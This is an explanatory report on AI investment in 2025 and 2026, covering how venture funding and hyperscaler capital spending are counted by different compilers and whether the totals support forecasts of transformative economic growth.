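# Investment in AI and whether it forecasts transformative economic change

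## What is counted as investment in AI, and what it is said to predict

Investment in AI takes two main forms. Investors buy shares in companies that develop AI, and companies buy the buildings, chips and power equipment that AI runs on. Both reached records in 2025, each in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Researchers, governments and investors often cite the totals as a sign of how much AI will change the economy. Whether the totals support that conclusion depends on what they count and how large a change is being predicted.

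### Buying shares and buying equipment

Venture capital is money given to young private companies in exchange for a share of ownership. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI researchers, raised $2 billion in venture capital in July 2025, according to the timeline in Stanford HAI's yearly compendium of AI statistics, the *AI Index Report 2026*. Companies raise this money in funding rounds, in which they sell new shares, usually to several investors at an agreed valuation. The earliest is the seed round, and later rounds are named by letter, such as the Series F in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, raised $13 billion in September 2025.

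The valuation is the price that the company and its investors put on the whole business. Anthropic's in that round was $183 billion "post-money", meaning that it included the new cash. The glossary of the US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), gives the example of an investor who pays $250,000 into a company valued at $1 million. The investor gets 20% of the company if the valuation excludes the payment, and 25% if it includes it. By the same arithmetic, the new investors bought about 7% of Anthropic. Nobody paid $170 billion for the rest, because a headline valuation applies the price of a small stake to the whole company. The company receives only the amount raised.

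Capital expenditure, or capex, is a company's spending on long-lived assets. The $40 billion that Google announced for data centers and AI infrastructure in Texas becomes capex as Google spends it. Depreciation is the value those assets lose as they wear out or go out of date. A $50,000 server that lasts five years loses an average of $10,000 a year, which its owner deducts from profit.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the goods, services and structures that an economy produces in a given period. A car assembled in Ohio adds to US GDP, and its American-made tires count once, as part of the car's price. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) defines productivity as a comparison of output with the inputs used to produce it. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. If a support team's agents close 15% more cases an hour, their labor productivity has risen by 15%, which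 is about the gain that Stanford HAI reports from studies of AI in customer support.

In everyday speech, "investment" covers buying both shares and chips, but national accountants separate the two. *Fundamental Concepts* (2019), a handbook from BEA, the bureau that compiles US GDP, classes shares as financial assets, which are claims on someone, and equipment as produced assets, which have to be made. Buying a new chip adds to the country's stock of equipment, while buying new shares only moves money from an investor to a company. The textbook chapter *Measuring the Size of the Economy* explains that only the chip is investment in the GDP sense, because the word misleads many beginners. Takeovers are also financial transactions. OpenAI's $6.5 billion purchase of a hardware start-up changed who owned the firm without producing any new assets, but Stanford HAI includes deals of this kind in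 corporate AI investment.

The same dollar can also be counted as both venture capital and capital expenditure (capex). Suppose a venture fund pays a start-up $1 billion for new shares. The start-up owns no data center, so it spends $600 million renting computing from a cloud company, which buys $600 million of servers to meet the order. A tally of venture capital shows $1 billion and a tally of capex shows $600 million. Adding them gives $1.6 billion of AI investment, but this counts $600 million twice. The example is close to how AI developers operate, since Stanford HAI notes that their computing bills consist largely of rented cloud capacity.

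The purchase adds a different amount to GDP. Statisticians count the servers as fixed investment and then subtract imports, because the investment figure includes foreign-made goods and GDP measures domestic production. If $500 million of the servers came from abroad, the purchase adds $100 million to GDP. BEA has also treated software as fixed investment since 1999 and research and development since 2013, so part of what the start-up spends on developing its model can count as investment even though it bought no machines.

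Venture capital data leave out a lot of AI spending, such as a data center that a large company pays for out of profits. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* cites an experimental estimate that AI-related capital formation in the European Union may have reached €294 billion in 2023, more than twice the venture capital that AI firms raised worldwide that year. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, warns that comparisons across such categories can make AI investment look more exceptional than it is.

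### How large a change counts as transformative

Rich economies grow slowly. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts growth in the advanced economies at 2.0% in 2025 and 2.1% in 2026, and expects 1.9% in 2027, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). For the United States, which receives most of the world's AI venture capital, the IMF forecasts growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027.

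Some forecasts say AI could bring much faster economic growth. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying AI could push growth to something like 10–15% a year. It also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness", which describes growth of 30% a year and beyond. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined "explosive growth" as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the output of all countries together. Because growth compounds, the gaps in output between these rates widen every year.

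| Annual growth | Where the figure comes from | Years for output to double | Output after ten years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Advanced economies in 2025, as Fortune reports | 35 | 122 |
| 10% | Lower end of Amodei's range | 7.3 | 259 |
| 15% | Upper end of Amodei's range | 5.0 | 405 |
| 30% | Davidson's threshold for explosive growth | 2.6 | 1,379 |

At the cautious end of the debate, Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to add a total of less than 2% to US GDP over ten years, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). In the table's first row, that would raise the final figure from 122 to at most about 124, a difference of roughly one ordinary year's growth.

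Transformative economic change means a lasting rise in growth on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. That scale is hard to quantify. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) cites an estimate that productivity growth in England rose from about 2% to about 5% per decade during the age of steam. The gain was only about 0.3 percentage points a year, which would be hard to detect in a modern economy's statistics. But growth had multiplied by 2.5, which would raise today's rate of 2% a year to 5%. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, treat the acceleration as about tenfold for the world as a whole, which would put a rich country's growth near 20% a year.

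The multiple is the more useful measure for AI, though halving the estimate of pre-industrial growth would double it. A reasonable lower bound for "transformative" growth is therefore around 5% a year in a country that used to grow at 2%. The 30% forecasts are far above that, and evidence that supports 5% might not support them.

The rise in growth also has to last. If AI made the economy 10% more productive over five years and then stopped improving it, growth would run near 4% for those five years and then drop back to 2%. That would be a very good result, but still an ordinary gain in productivity. One side in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a published debate on explosive growth, defines it as at least ten times the past century's growth rate, sustained for a decade or more.

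Past technologies have been very important without being transformative in this sense. Davidson observes that GDP per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. Electricity, cars and computers all spread within that period. Each drew enormous investment and changed daily life, but the growth rate stayed about the same.

### Three claims about the money

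Investment figures are appealing partly because they already exist. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the president's economists at the White House, asks whether AI could match the Industrial Revolution. It acknowledges that AI's future impact is uncertain and therefore concentrates on what can be measured today, including investment. But a forecast based on total spending can rest on any of three claims, which people often fail to distinguish.

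One claim is that the spending raises output now. Builders, electricians and chipmakers earn money from it, and GDP counts their work whether or not the finished data center proves useful. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) describes AI-driven demand boosting the economies of countries in the technology supply chain, and Fortune reports the fund's view in October that the AI boom was offsetting damage from higher oil and gas prices. The evidence for this claim is in the national accounts: how much firms spent, how much of that went on imports, and what the same workers and money would have done otherwise. This evidence is of little use for predicting the 2030s. The fund's October forecasts assume that the boom in AI demand will moderate.

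A second claim is that the spending is evidence of what investors believe about AI. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people believe or want from what they pay for. Investors who put billions into AI presumably expect a lot from it, and they may know things that outsiders do not. The OECD interprets the surge in venture funding partly as a reflection of investor confidence in AI's "transformative potential".

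Inferring transformative economic change from AI investment takes two steps, and either can fail. First, the investment has to reflect a belief in large effects. Checking this requires working out how much revenue and growth would justify the spending, and whether a more ordinary motive, such as fear of losing customers to a rival, would explain it equally well. Second, the belief has to be a good one, which can be judged by investors' record in earlier surges. Stock and bond prices provide a cross-check, since people who expected growth of 10% a year ought to behave differently in those markets too. So do the opinions of informed people with no money in the sector. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of expectations for 2030, economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress, the one they associated with major increases in growth.

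What investors hope to earn from AI also differs from what the economy stands to gain. Stanford HAI cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators have historically captured only about 3% of the total social return on major technologies. If that holds for AI, the technology could have a very large economic effect even if expected profits are modest or actual profits are disappointing.

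The remaining claim is that the spending helps cause the effects. The weaker form of this claim is hard to dispute, since training and running AI systems costs money up front. The OECD credits venture capital with having "drastically accelerated" the spread of AI, though it notes that decades of government-funded research laid the scientific foundations. The stronger form comes from growth theory. If an economy's machines double while its workforce stays fixed, output less than doubles, because each worker has more machines than they can use well. If both double, output roughly doubles. A larger workforce also produces more ideas, which pushes output past double, and some of the extra output can pay for the next expansion. Davidson argues that this kind of loop accelerated growth over the past 10,000 years, when more output supported more people. The loop ended when families in richer societies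 began to have fewer children. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI could restore it, since a company can expand the workforce by buying chips to run AI workers.

The claim that investment in AI will cause transformative economic change depends on whether AI can do nearly all the work that people do. If some essential tasks still need humans, those tasks become the bottleneck, and adding more chips brings the usual diminishing returns. Evidence for the claim would therefore include AI systems taking over more of people's work as spending on computing rises, and firms and regions that receive more funding later becoming more productive than similar ones that received less. That comparison would have to account for investors picking firms they already expect to do well.

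Some of the three claims can be true while others are false. Spending can raise output this year even if the belief behind it is mistaken. It can also ruin the people who funded it but leave behind something that others use for decades. Marciniak makes the latter point about the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, and concludes that a transformative technology and an investment bubble can occur together.

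Stanford HAI and the OECD both publish AI funding figures but differ somewhat in how much they read into them. Stanford HAI introduces its data by calling the scale and direction of investment "a signal of the technology's broader economic trajectory", but adds later in the same chapter that investment patterns alone are a poor way to assess AI's full economic impact. The OECD calls AI's long-term prospects strong, though it cautions that "past trends are not always accurately indicative of future performance", a warning about investment outcomes rather than economic growth.

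Recent history gives some support for this caution. According to the OECD, venture funding for AI firms fell by more than half between 2021 and 2023, as venture capital declined generally, and only regained its 2021 level in 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT midway through that decline. Anyone using funding totals to gauge AI's economic future would have lowered their forecast just as large numbers of people began using the technology.

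## How venture funding in AI is counted, and what the counts show

Most venture capital figures come from private data companies rather than statistical offices. Stanford HAI gets its AI funding data from Quid, and the OECD uses Preqin. The accounting firm KPMG uses PitchBook's data in its quarterly report, *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), and many news reports use Crunchbase's counts. The data companies differ in which funding rounds they include, and both they and the organizations using their data define AI companies differently. As a result, Stanford HAI's total for 2025 is $86 billion higher than the OECD's.

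### From announcement to database entry

Wayve, a British developer of self-driving technology, announced a funding round in the first quarter of 2026. In April the chipmakers AMD, Qualcomm and Arm added money, which brought the round to $1.26 billion, according to KPMG. Anyone compiling funding data has to find the deal, decide whether Wayve is an AI company, and assign the round a date and a funding stage.

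Billion-dollar rounds are easy to find because they make the news. Smaller rounds may appear only in a regulatory filing, or months later when an investor confirms them, and some never become public. Other rounds are public but have no disclosed amount, including 324 of the 5,505 AI funding events that Stanford HAI lists for 2025. HAI's average deal size can be reproduced only if those 324 add nothing to the total. The OECD's online database fills some such gaps with a median value. The choice of method hardly affects the dollar total, because 324 deals at the OECD's median of $5 million would add about $1.6 billion, or half a percent.

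Whether Wayve counts as an AI company matters more. KPMG's breakdown of venture capital by industry has categories for software, transportation and energy but none for AI, because AI companies appear in all of them. Compilers add the AI label separately, and can apply it strictly or loosely. KPMG sometimes applies it loosely, describing ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as an "AI-powered content platform" and using the same adjective for Anduril, which makes weapons. Self-driving cars are a large borderline case. The OECD's data places them in the industry that attracted the most AI venture capital from 2012 to 2022, $147.4 billion.

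Assigning a funding round to a quarter also takes judgment. KPMG's quarterly report treats Wayve's April funding as an addition to a first-quarter round. Its later press release (KPMG, 2026) lists the whole $1.3 billion among the largest AI rounds of the second quarter. Either is defensible, but the choice can move more than a billion dollars from one quarter to the next.

PitchBook assigns a round's stage by its series letter when the letter is known. Series A and B count as early, C and D as late, and E onward as "venture growth". When the letter isn't known, PitchBook looks at the company's age, its earlier rounds and its investors. If a private equity firm is the only investor, PitchBook usually classes the deal as private equity, and KPMG leaves it out of its venture count.

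The totals keep changing after publication. KPMG's first figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 was $138.1 billion, according to InVenture's *Global Venture Capital Investment Peaks in 2025*. KPMG (2026) had cut it to $128.6 billion by April 2026, then raised it to $131.2 billion in July. Even the figure for the last quarter of 2021 changed, from $210.8 billion in KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026) to $206.2 billion in the next edition.

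Late reporting changes the number of deals more than the dollar total, because the deals reported late are mostly small. This can make the number of deals appear to fall when it has not. In July KPMG reported that the number had dropped from 10,277 in the first quarter of 2026 to about 8,450 in the second, the lowest since 2017. But the 10,277 included deals added over three months. KPMG's initial count for the first quarter was 8,464, almost the same as its initial count for the second. Comparing the latest quarter with an earlier one is more accurate when both figures are initial counts.

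### What each compiler includes

Stanford HAI's "private AI investment" covers all private financing, including private equity, for AI companies that have received more than $1.5 million since 2013. Its wider measure, corporate AI investment, adds mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings, and totaled $581.7 billion in 2025. Neither measure includes what established companies spend on their own AI research (Our World in Data, 2026).

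The OECD counts only venture capital, including venture investments by corporations. It identifies AI firms partly from Preqin's own categories and partly from an automated analysis of keywords in each firm's description. *Preqin data*, the OECD's note on method, says that a laboratory at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia processes the data and that the estimates cover "AI and data firms". That category is broader than AI alone, so a company that analyzes customer data for shops might well qualify.

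The OECD's coverage has also grown. In a 2021 OECD paper, Tricot used Preqin data on 8,300 AI firms and 20,549 deals from 2012 to 2020. The current OECD brief covers more than 33,000 firms and nearly 85,000 deals from 2012 to 2025. New deals are unlikely to account for all of that growth, because they would have had to average almost 13,000 a year since 2020, and dividing the OECD's 2025 total by its average deal size gives only about 7,200 deals for that year. Many of the additions are probably older deals that Preqin found later, or older companies that the keyword analysis now classifies as AI, and the most recent year in such a series is always the least complete.

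PitchBook counts equity that start-ups receive from outside individuals, venture firms and corporations, including deals that are partly debt. It leaves out money from accelerators, which are short training programs for start-ups. Its rules for growth rounds also exclude companies that have already been through a merger, a buyout or a public offering. This exclusion affects the largest AI developers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raised $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the rocket company SpaceX bought it that same quarter. SpaceX then raised $75 billion on the stock market in June, which KPMG records as an "exit" for investors and not as venture capital. In the second quarter, OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidentially to list their shares. If they do, the money they raise afterwards will not count as venture funding either, so venture totals for AI could fall sharply without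 investors having lost any confidence.

Press reports use Crunchbase's data, and so does a separate AI investment series from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Our World in Data republishes that series. Crunchbase counts Waymo, the robotaxi company, as an AI company because AI drives its cars, according to AlgeriaTech. The set of companies Crunchbase labels as AI also seems to change over time. In October 2025 Reuters reported, using Crunchbase's numbers, that AI companies had received about 46% of venture funding in the third quarter. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) gave the AI share a year later as 64%, up 14 points from the third quarter of 2025. That implies 50% for the 2025 quarter, four points above the Reuters figure, so either deals recorded late or a change of labels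 had raised it.

Compilers' figures differ by much more than four points. The OECD says AI firms received 61% of the world's venture capital in 2025. The data company CB Insights put the share at 51% for the year up to the autumn, according to the law firm Foley's *What's new in venture capital?* (2025). Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) put it at "more than a quarter". The number of deals a compiler finds affects a percentage less than it affects a dollar total, so most of this spread must come from different definitions of an AI company. Whether AI took the majority of venture funding in 2025 depends on the definition used.

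### Why the totals for 2025 disagree

The two most detailed sources give very different figures for the same year. The table shows their published figures, except in the rows for "other AI" and for companies outside the United States, which were calculated by subtraction.

| Billions of dollars, unless stated | OECD (Preqin), venture capital | Stanford HAI (Quid), private AI investment |
|---|---|---|
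| All AI, 2021 | 257.3 | 145.4 |
| All AI, 2025 | 258.7 | 344.7 |
| Generative AI, 2025 | 35.3 | 170.9 |
| Other AI, 2025 | 223.4 | 173.8 |
| US companies, 2025 | 194 | 285.9 |
| Companies elsewhere, 2025 | 64.7 | 58.8 |
| Average deal, 2025 (millions) | 35.8 | 66.5 |

Stanford HAI's figure for generative AI investment is nearly five times the OECD's, and classification explains most of the difference. The OECD's five largest AI deals of 2025 came to nearly $63 billion, far more than the $35.3 billion it reports for all generative AI, so a large part of those deals must fall outside the category. OpenAI's $40 billion round alone exceeds the category's total. The OECD lists Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, which all develop generative models, under "IT infrastructure and hosting", an industry that received $109.3 billion. A company could carry both labels, but the generative AI total is too small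 to include all the big model developers. The OECD's figure is therefore a poor measure of how much money went to generative AI, and Stanford HAI's is better.

Relabeling companies within AI would not change either overall total, so it cannot explain the $86 billion gap between them. The gap comes entirely from the United States. Elsewhere, the OECD counts about $6 billion more than Stanford HAI. The gap also seems to come from large deals, because Stanford HAI counts more money in fewer deals. Dividing each total by its average deal size gives about 5,200 deals for Stanford HAI and 7,200 for the OECD.

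Private equity is the most likely cause of the $86 billion gap, because private equity firms make large investments and only Stanford HAI counts them. But its published total combines private equity with venture capital, so readers can't use it to work out how much of the gap private equity explains. Timing probably explains little. The OECD downloaded its data on January 9, 2026, before Preqin could have recorded every December deal, but the deals Preqin adds late are mostly small.

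The British figures give some idea of how much the classification of a single deal can matter. The OECD mentions three deals with British AI firms that came to $6.7 billion. Stanford HAI's total for the United Kingdom is $5.9 billion, so it must leave out at least part of one of them. Quid may not count the company involved as an AI company, may assign it to another country, or may classify the deal as a minority stake.

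The figures for 2021 are harder to reconcile. Including private equity can only raise Stanford HAI's total, yet its total for 2021 is $112 billion lower than the OECD's. Something must have added much more to the OECD's count in 2021 than in 2025, plausibly the breadth of its AI label. Venture capital overall peaked in 2021, when the pandemic drew money into remote work and telemedicine. Many of the software companies that raised money then would have mentioned data or machine learning in their descriptions. In 2025 more of the money went to companies such as OpenAI, which every compiler classes as AI, so a broad label would have added less.

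Uneven coverage may also play a part. Preqin's total for all venture capital was about 7% higher than PitchBook's in 2021 but 16% lower in 2025. If Quid's coverage resembles PitchBook's, this would change the ratio of the OECD's total to Stanford HAI's by a factor of about 1.3 between the two years. The ratio actually changed by a factor of 2.4. The rest comes from some mixture of scope and labels, which can't be separated using the published totals.

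People can therefore say that AI funding has more than doubled since 2021, or that it has only just recovered, and cite a reputable source for either. The OECD's series is in current dollars and would show a small decline if adjusted for inflation. Stanford HAI's wider measure, corporate AI investment, rose 61% over the same period. In all of these sources, AI funding fell after 2021 and more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. A forecast based on the recent surge therefore has firmer support than one based on funding having reached a new record.

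### Venture funding in 2026

The surge then grew much larger. KPMG counted $330.9 billion of venture capital of all kinds in the first quarter of 2026, including $122 billion for OpenAI, $30.6 billion for Anthropic and $20 billion for xAI. The second quarter brought $227.4 billion, including $65 billion for Anthropic. KPMG's total for the third quarter was $170.9 billion, still about 40% more than a year earlier.

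Crunchbase's totals are consistently lower than KPMG's. For the third quarter of 2025, KPMG's *Global VC investment remains strong, driven by AI* (2025) reported $120.7 billion, while Crunchbase reported $97 billion. The table compares their totals for the quarters since.

| Billions of dollars | KPMG, first count | KPMG, July 2026 edition | Crunchbase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 120.7 | 120.1 | 97 |
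| Q4 2025 | 138.1 | 131.2 | n/a |
| Q1 2026 | 330.9 | 332.9 | about 300 |
| Q2 2026 | 227.4 | 227.4 | about 212 |
| Q3 2026 | 170.9 | n/a | 159 |

The Crunchbase figure for the second quarter of 2026 is inferred from the 25% fall that International Business Times reports for the third quarter. KPMG's numbers also show a 25% fall. The two series agree much more closely on that change than on the level of funding, which is a reason to trust changes within one series more than comparisons between two.

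KPMG's counts for the first nine months of 2026 add up to $731 billion. Its full-year record is $750.9 billion, set in 2021, so an ordinary fourth quarter would easily break it. *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), a report in the Russian business daily Kommersant, gives $698.3 billion for the same nine months, and Crunchbase's figures add up to roughly $670 billion.

AI companies received most of this. In the United States, they took $355.9 billion of the $412.7 billion that start-ups raised in the first half, or 86%, according to SiliconANGLE's *US venture funding hits $412.7B in first half as AI deals dominate* (2026). That is more than Stanford HAI counted for AI start-ups worldwide in all of 2025, although the two sources may classify different companies as AI. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that AI received 82.7% of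 the $515.8 billion in US funding over the first three quarters. Subtracting the first-half figures leaves AI with about $71 billion of the $103 billion raised in the third quarter, or 69%. Revisions to the first-half data would change that share, but it is consistent with Crunchbase's global numbers, in which AI's share also fell in the third quarter, to $102 billion of $159 billion, or 64%.

### How much depends on a few rounds

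In the OECD's data for 2025, half of all AI venture deals were worth $5 million or less. But deals of more than $100 million made up 73% of the total value. Deals of more than $1 billion alone made up almost half, and the five largest about a quarter. Early-stage companies accounted for three-quarters of the deals but only a quarter of the value.

Large rounds also dominate American venture capital as a whole. The *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2025), a joint report by PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association, found that megadeals made up 70% of US deal value in the first nine months of 2025.

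This concentration means a few large rounds can account for all of a quarter's growth, as they did in the first quarter of 2026. According to KPMG's April figures, global venture capital rose 157%, from $128.6 billion in the previous quarter to $330.9 billion. Ten rounds of $2 billion or more supplied over $206 billion of the first-quarter total. Without them, the total would have been about $125 billion, slightly less than in the previous quarter.

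That comparison is a little unfair, because it removes the largest rounds from only one of the two quarters. If the ten largest rounds of late 2025 had totaled $20 billion, for example, the rest of the market would have grown 15%, from about $109 billion to $125 billion, which is healthy but far below 157%.

Total venture capital fell by 32% from the first quarter to the second. KPMG puts the ten largest deals of the second quarter at $105 billion. Excluding the ten largest deals in each quarter, venture capital fell by less than 4%, from about $127 billion to $122 billion. Most of the market had also barely changed earlier, when the total more than doubled.

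US data show the same pattern. In the first quarter of 2026, five companies raised $195.6 billion, according to the *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records* gives the US total as $267.2 billion, which would be 73.2% lower without the five largest deals. The remaining $72 billion or so is close to the $72.6 billion that US companies of all sizes raised in the previous quarter.

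Removing the largest deals shows that the quarterly growth rate is a poor guide to the broader market, though the resulting total is no more accurate, since investors did commit the money. KPMG's figures show a fall of 32% in the second quarter, but they would have shown a rise of 66% if OpenAI had completed its $122 billion round one quarter later.

Funding was less concentrated in the third quarter than in the first, when four companies took 65% of the money, by AlgeriaTech's account. Crunchbase counted a record 27 rounds of $1 billion or more in the third quarter, up from 14 in the first, but together they took only about a third of the money. Databricks and Safe Superintelligence, an AI laboratory, raised the most, at $5 billion each. Because the third-quarter total depended less on a few companies, it is a better measure of general enthusiasm for AI than the earlier record total.

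The money also comes from few investors. Five venture firms raised 73.1% of the new money for US venture funds in the first quarter of 2026. PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) found that funds of at least $500 million hold 58.7% of the money that US venture firms have yet to invest, up from 39.9% a decade earlier. According to KPMG, corporations took part in rounds worth $149.1 billion in the second quarter, about two-thirds of the global total. That figure counts the full value of each round, so the corporations themselves invested less. Some of them were suppliers investing in their own customers.

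Concentration of funding in a few large rounds weakens the totals as evidence of what investors believe. A hundred billion dollars spread over 10,000 deals would reflect thousands of separate judgments about AI, while the same amount in one round reflects the judgment of a much smaller group, who have often seen the same presentation and know who else is investing. The dollar total can therefore double even if few investors have changed their minds.

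### The US share, and what the figures miss in China

The United States dominates by any count. Its companies received 75% of AI venture capital in 2025 according to the OECD, 83% of private AI investment according to Stanford HAI, and 85% of AI funding according to CB Insights data cited by Foley. American venture capital also recovered sooner from its slump. US deal value in 2025 was only 8% below its 2021 level, according to PitchBook and NVCA, while the global figure was 32% below, according to KPMG.

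These shares show where companies are based, not where their money comes from. US investors supplied about $124 billion of the AI venture capital that the OECD could trace to a country, while US companies received $194 billion. The investor figures are rough because the OECD could not identify the investor's country for another $36 billion. When investors from several countries join a round, it also divides the money equally among those countries, regardless of how much each investor paid. Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence* (2024) warns that assigning companies to the country of their headquarters may overlook cross-border structures.

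The comparison with China needs the most care because much Chinese investment comes through government guidance funds, which the state sets up both to earn a return and to advance its strategic priorities. Stanford HAI counts $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. But it also cites an estimate that guidance funds put $912 billion into Chinese companies of all kinds between 2000 and 2023, including about $184 billion into AI companies. The AI portion alone is more than the $131.8 billion of private AI investment that Quid records for China from 2013 to 2025.

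Adding the two Chinese figures would reduce the US lead since 2013 from 5.7 times to 2.4 times. This is only a rough guide, because the figures cover different periods and Quid may already have counted a guidance fund's money if the fund joined a private round. The estimate also ends in 2023, so it excludes the additional $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies that China announced in March 2025.

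China's private funding has also increased since then. According to KPMG, DeepSeek, ByteDance, StepFun and Moonshot AI raised a combined $14.9 billion in four rounds in the second quarter of 2026, more than the $12.4 billion that Stanford HAI recorded for all Chinese AI companies in all of 2025.

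## How corporate spending on data centers and chips is measured

Capital spending on AI infrastructure is easier to count than venture funding because most of it comes from five listed companies that publish audited accounts: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The industry calls them hyperscalers, meaning the largest operators of cloud data centers. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) compiled the five firms' annual capital spending to work out how much economic growth it implies. The total rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and was forecast to reach about $755 billion in 2026.

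US accounting rules do not define "capital expenditure". Each company uses its own definition, and the differences add up to tens of billions of dollars a year.

### From a company's accounts to a total

The usual starting point is the cash flow statement in a company's annual report, which lists purchases of property and equipment. Amazon reported $131.8 billion of these purchases in 2025. It also received $3.5 billion from property sales and incentives, so its net spending was $128.3 billion. Wachter and Wachter use the $131.8 billion figure.

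The line records payments, which can lag behind purchases. Microsoft's unpaid bills for property and equipment rose from $6.9 billion in June 2025 to $22.6 billion in March 2026, so it bought about $15.7 billion more than it paid for over those nine months.

Fiscal years cause a larger problem. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June and Oracle's in May, and the series labels each fiscal year by the calendar year in which it ends. Microsoft's figure for "2025" therefore covers July 2024 to June 2025. For 2026, Wachter and Wachter switch both companies to periods close to calendar years, so the change from 2025 to 2026 includes 18 months of growth for these two firms and 12 for the others.

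The quarterly figures in the same paper allow a rough correction. Microsoft spent about $83 billion in calendar 2025, compared with $65 billion in the series, and Oracle spent about $34 billion in the year to November, compared with $21 billion. With those substitutions, the five-firm total for 2025 is about $413 billion, and forecast growth for 2026 falls from 98% to 83%.

### Leases

A company can also lease a data center. If the lease covers most of the asset's useful life, accountants generally treat it as a finance lease and record both the asset and a debt on the company's books, much as if the company had bought it on credit. Payments on an ordinary operating lease are running costs, like office rent.

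Suppose a company takes a finance lease on a $10 billion data center and repays the debt evenly over ten years. The cash measures that Amazon and Alphabet use would count none of this as capex. Meta's measure adds repayments of lease principal, so it would count $1 billion a year. A measure that included new finance leases in full would count $10 billion in the year the lease began.

Microsoft's cash line probably excludes finance leases, although Wachter and Wachter write that it includes them. The line shows $19.4 billion for July to September 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the four largest spenders, gives totals and growth rates that imply about $35 billion for Microsoft in the same quarter. The most likely explanation for the gap is that only Fitzgerald's figure includes finance leases. If so, Microsoft's jump from $65 billion to $175 billion in the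 five-firm series may partly reflect a change of definition. The 2026 number draws on analysts' notes of what Microsoft's managers said on earnings calls, where they probably use the broader measure.

The total depends on the measurement convention. Fitzgerald's numbers imply that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $250 billion in 2024, while Wachter and Wachter's add up to $219 billion.

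Neither measure includes signed leases that have not yet begun. Microsoft had $92.7 billion of these in June 2025 and $196.6 billion in March 2026, mostly for data centers, with start dates running into its 2031 fiscal year. Alphabet's rose from $58.5 billion to $75.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026. According to Fitzgerald, Alphabet reported $152 billion of leases yet to begin "and other obligations" in October, along with $924 billion of future purchase commitments. Its purchase commitments had been $332.4 billion in March. Such commitments will appear in a company's accounts over many years, some of them as running costs.

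Meta owns 20% of two data center projects, one in Louisiana and one in Texas, and has committed to pay 20% of their expected $41 billion cost. It will lease the finished buildings, starting in 2029 in Louisiana and 2028 in Texas. The other $33 billion or so is being spent on Meta's behalf without appearing in Meta's capex, and Fitzgerald is unsure whether even Meta's 20% share will appear there.

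### What the totals include besides AI, and what they leave out

None of the five companies reports AI spending separately. Amazon's capex pays for warehouses, delivery, robots and satellites as well as data centers. Its cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65%, of Amazon's $78.7 billion in capex in the third quarter of 2026. AWS also runs websites and databases unrelated to AI.

One crude way to isolate AI spending is to treat 2022 as a normal year and count only spending above its level. That gives $226 billion for 2025 and a forecast of $600 billion for 2026. These figures could be too low, because the companies were already buying some AI equipment in 2022, or too high, because their other businesses have grown since. The non-AI share matters less as the total rises. If ordinary spending is still about $155 billion, it made up 41% of the 2025 total but only 21% of the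 2026 forecast.

The totals also leave out a good deal of AI infrastructure. Specialist computing providers, sometimes called "neoclouds", own data centers full of AI chips and rent out the computing power. CoreWeave is the largest, and its customers include the hyperscalers. Accounting rules treat CoreWeave's contracts as services because the customer does not control a particular set of machines. When Microsoft rents computing power from a neocloud, the payments go into Microsoft's operating costs and the chips appear in the neocloud's capex. A hyperscaler that switches from building to renting therefore reports lower capex even if it uses as many chips as before.

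For the same reason, adding the specialists' capex to the five-firm total does not count anything twice. Wachter and Wachter put the combined capex of CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN, Lambda and xAI at about $17 billion in 2024 and $41 billion in 2025, and expect about $95 billion in 2026. xAI, now part of SpaceX, builds data centers for its own use. The figures for Crusoe and Lambda are estimates from press reports, since neither publishes audited accounts.

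Oracle's capex understates investment in its data centers in another way. Under its largest AI contracts, customers either pay for the chips in advance or buy the chips themselves and supply them to Oracle, which leaves this equipment out of its capex. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the computing equipment going into Oracle's data centers at the height of construction is 1.3 to 2 times what the reported figure suggests.

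Higher prices, by contrast, raise the totals without adding capacity. In April 2026 Meta raised its capex forecast for the year by $10 billion, citing mainly higher component prices. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, reports that Microsoft's spending from July to September also reflected higher memory and storage costs. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data center, so a 15% rise in equipment prices raises the total cost by about 10%.

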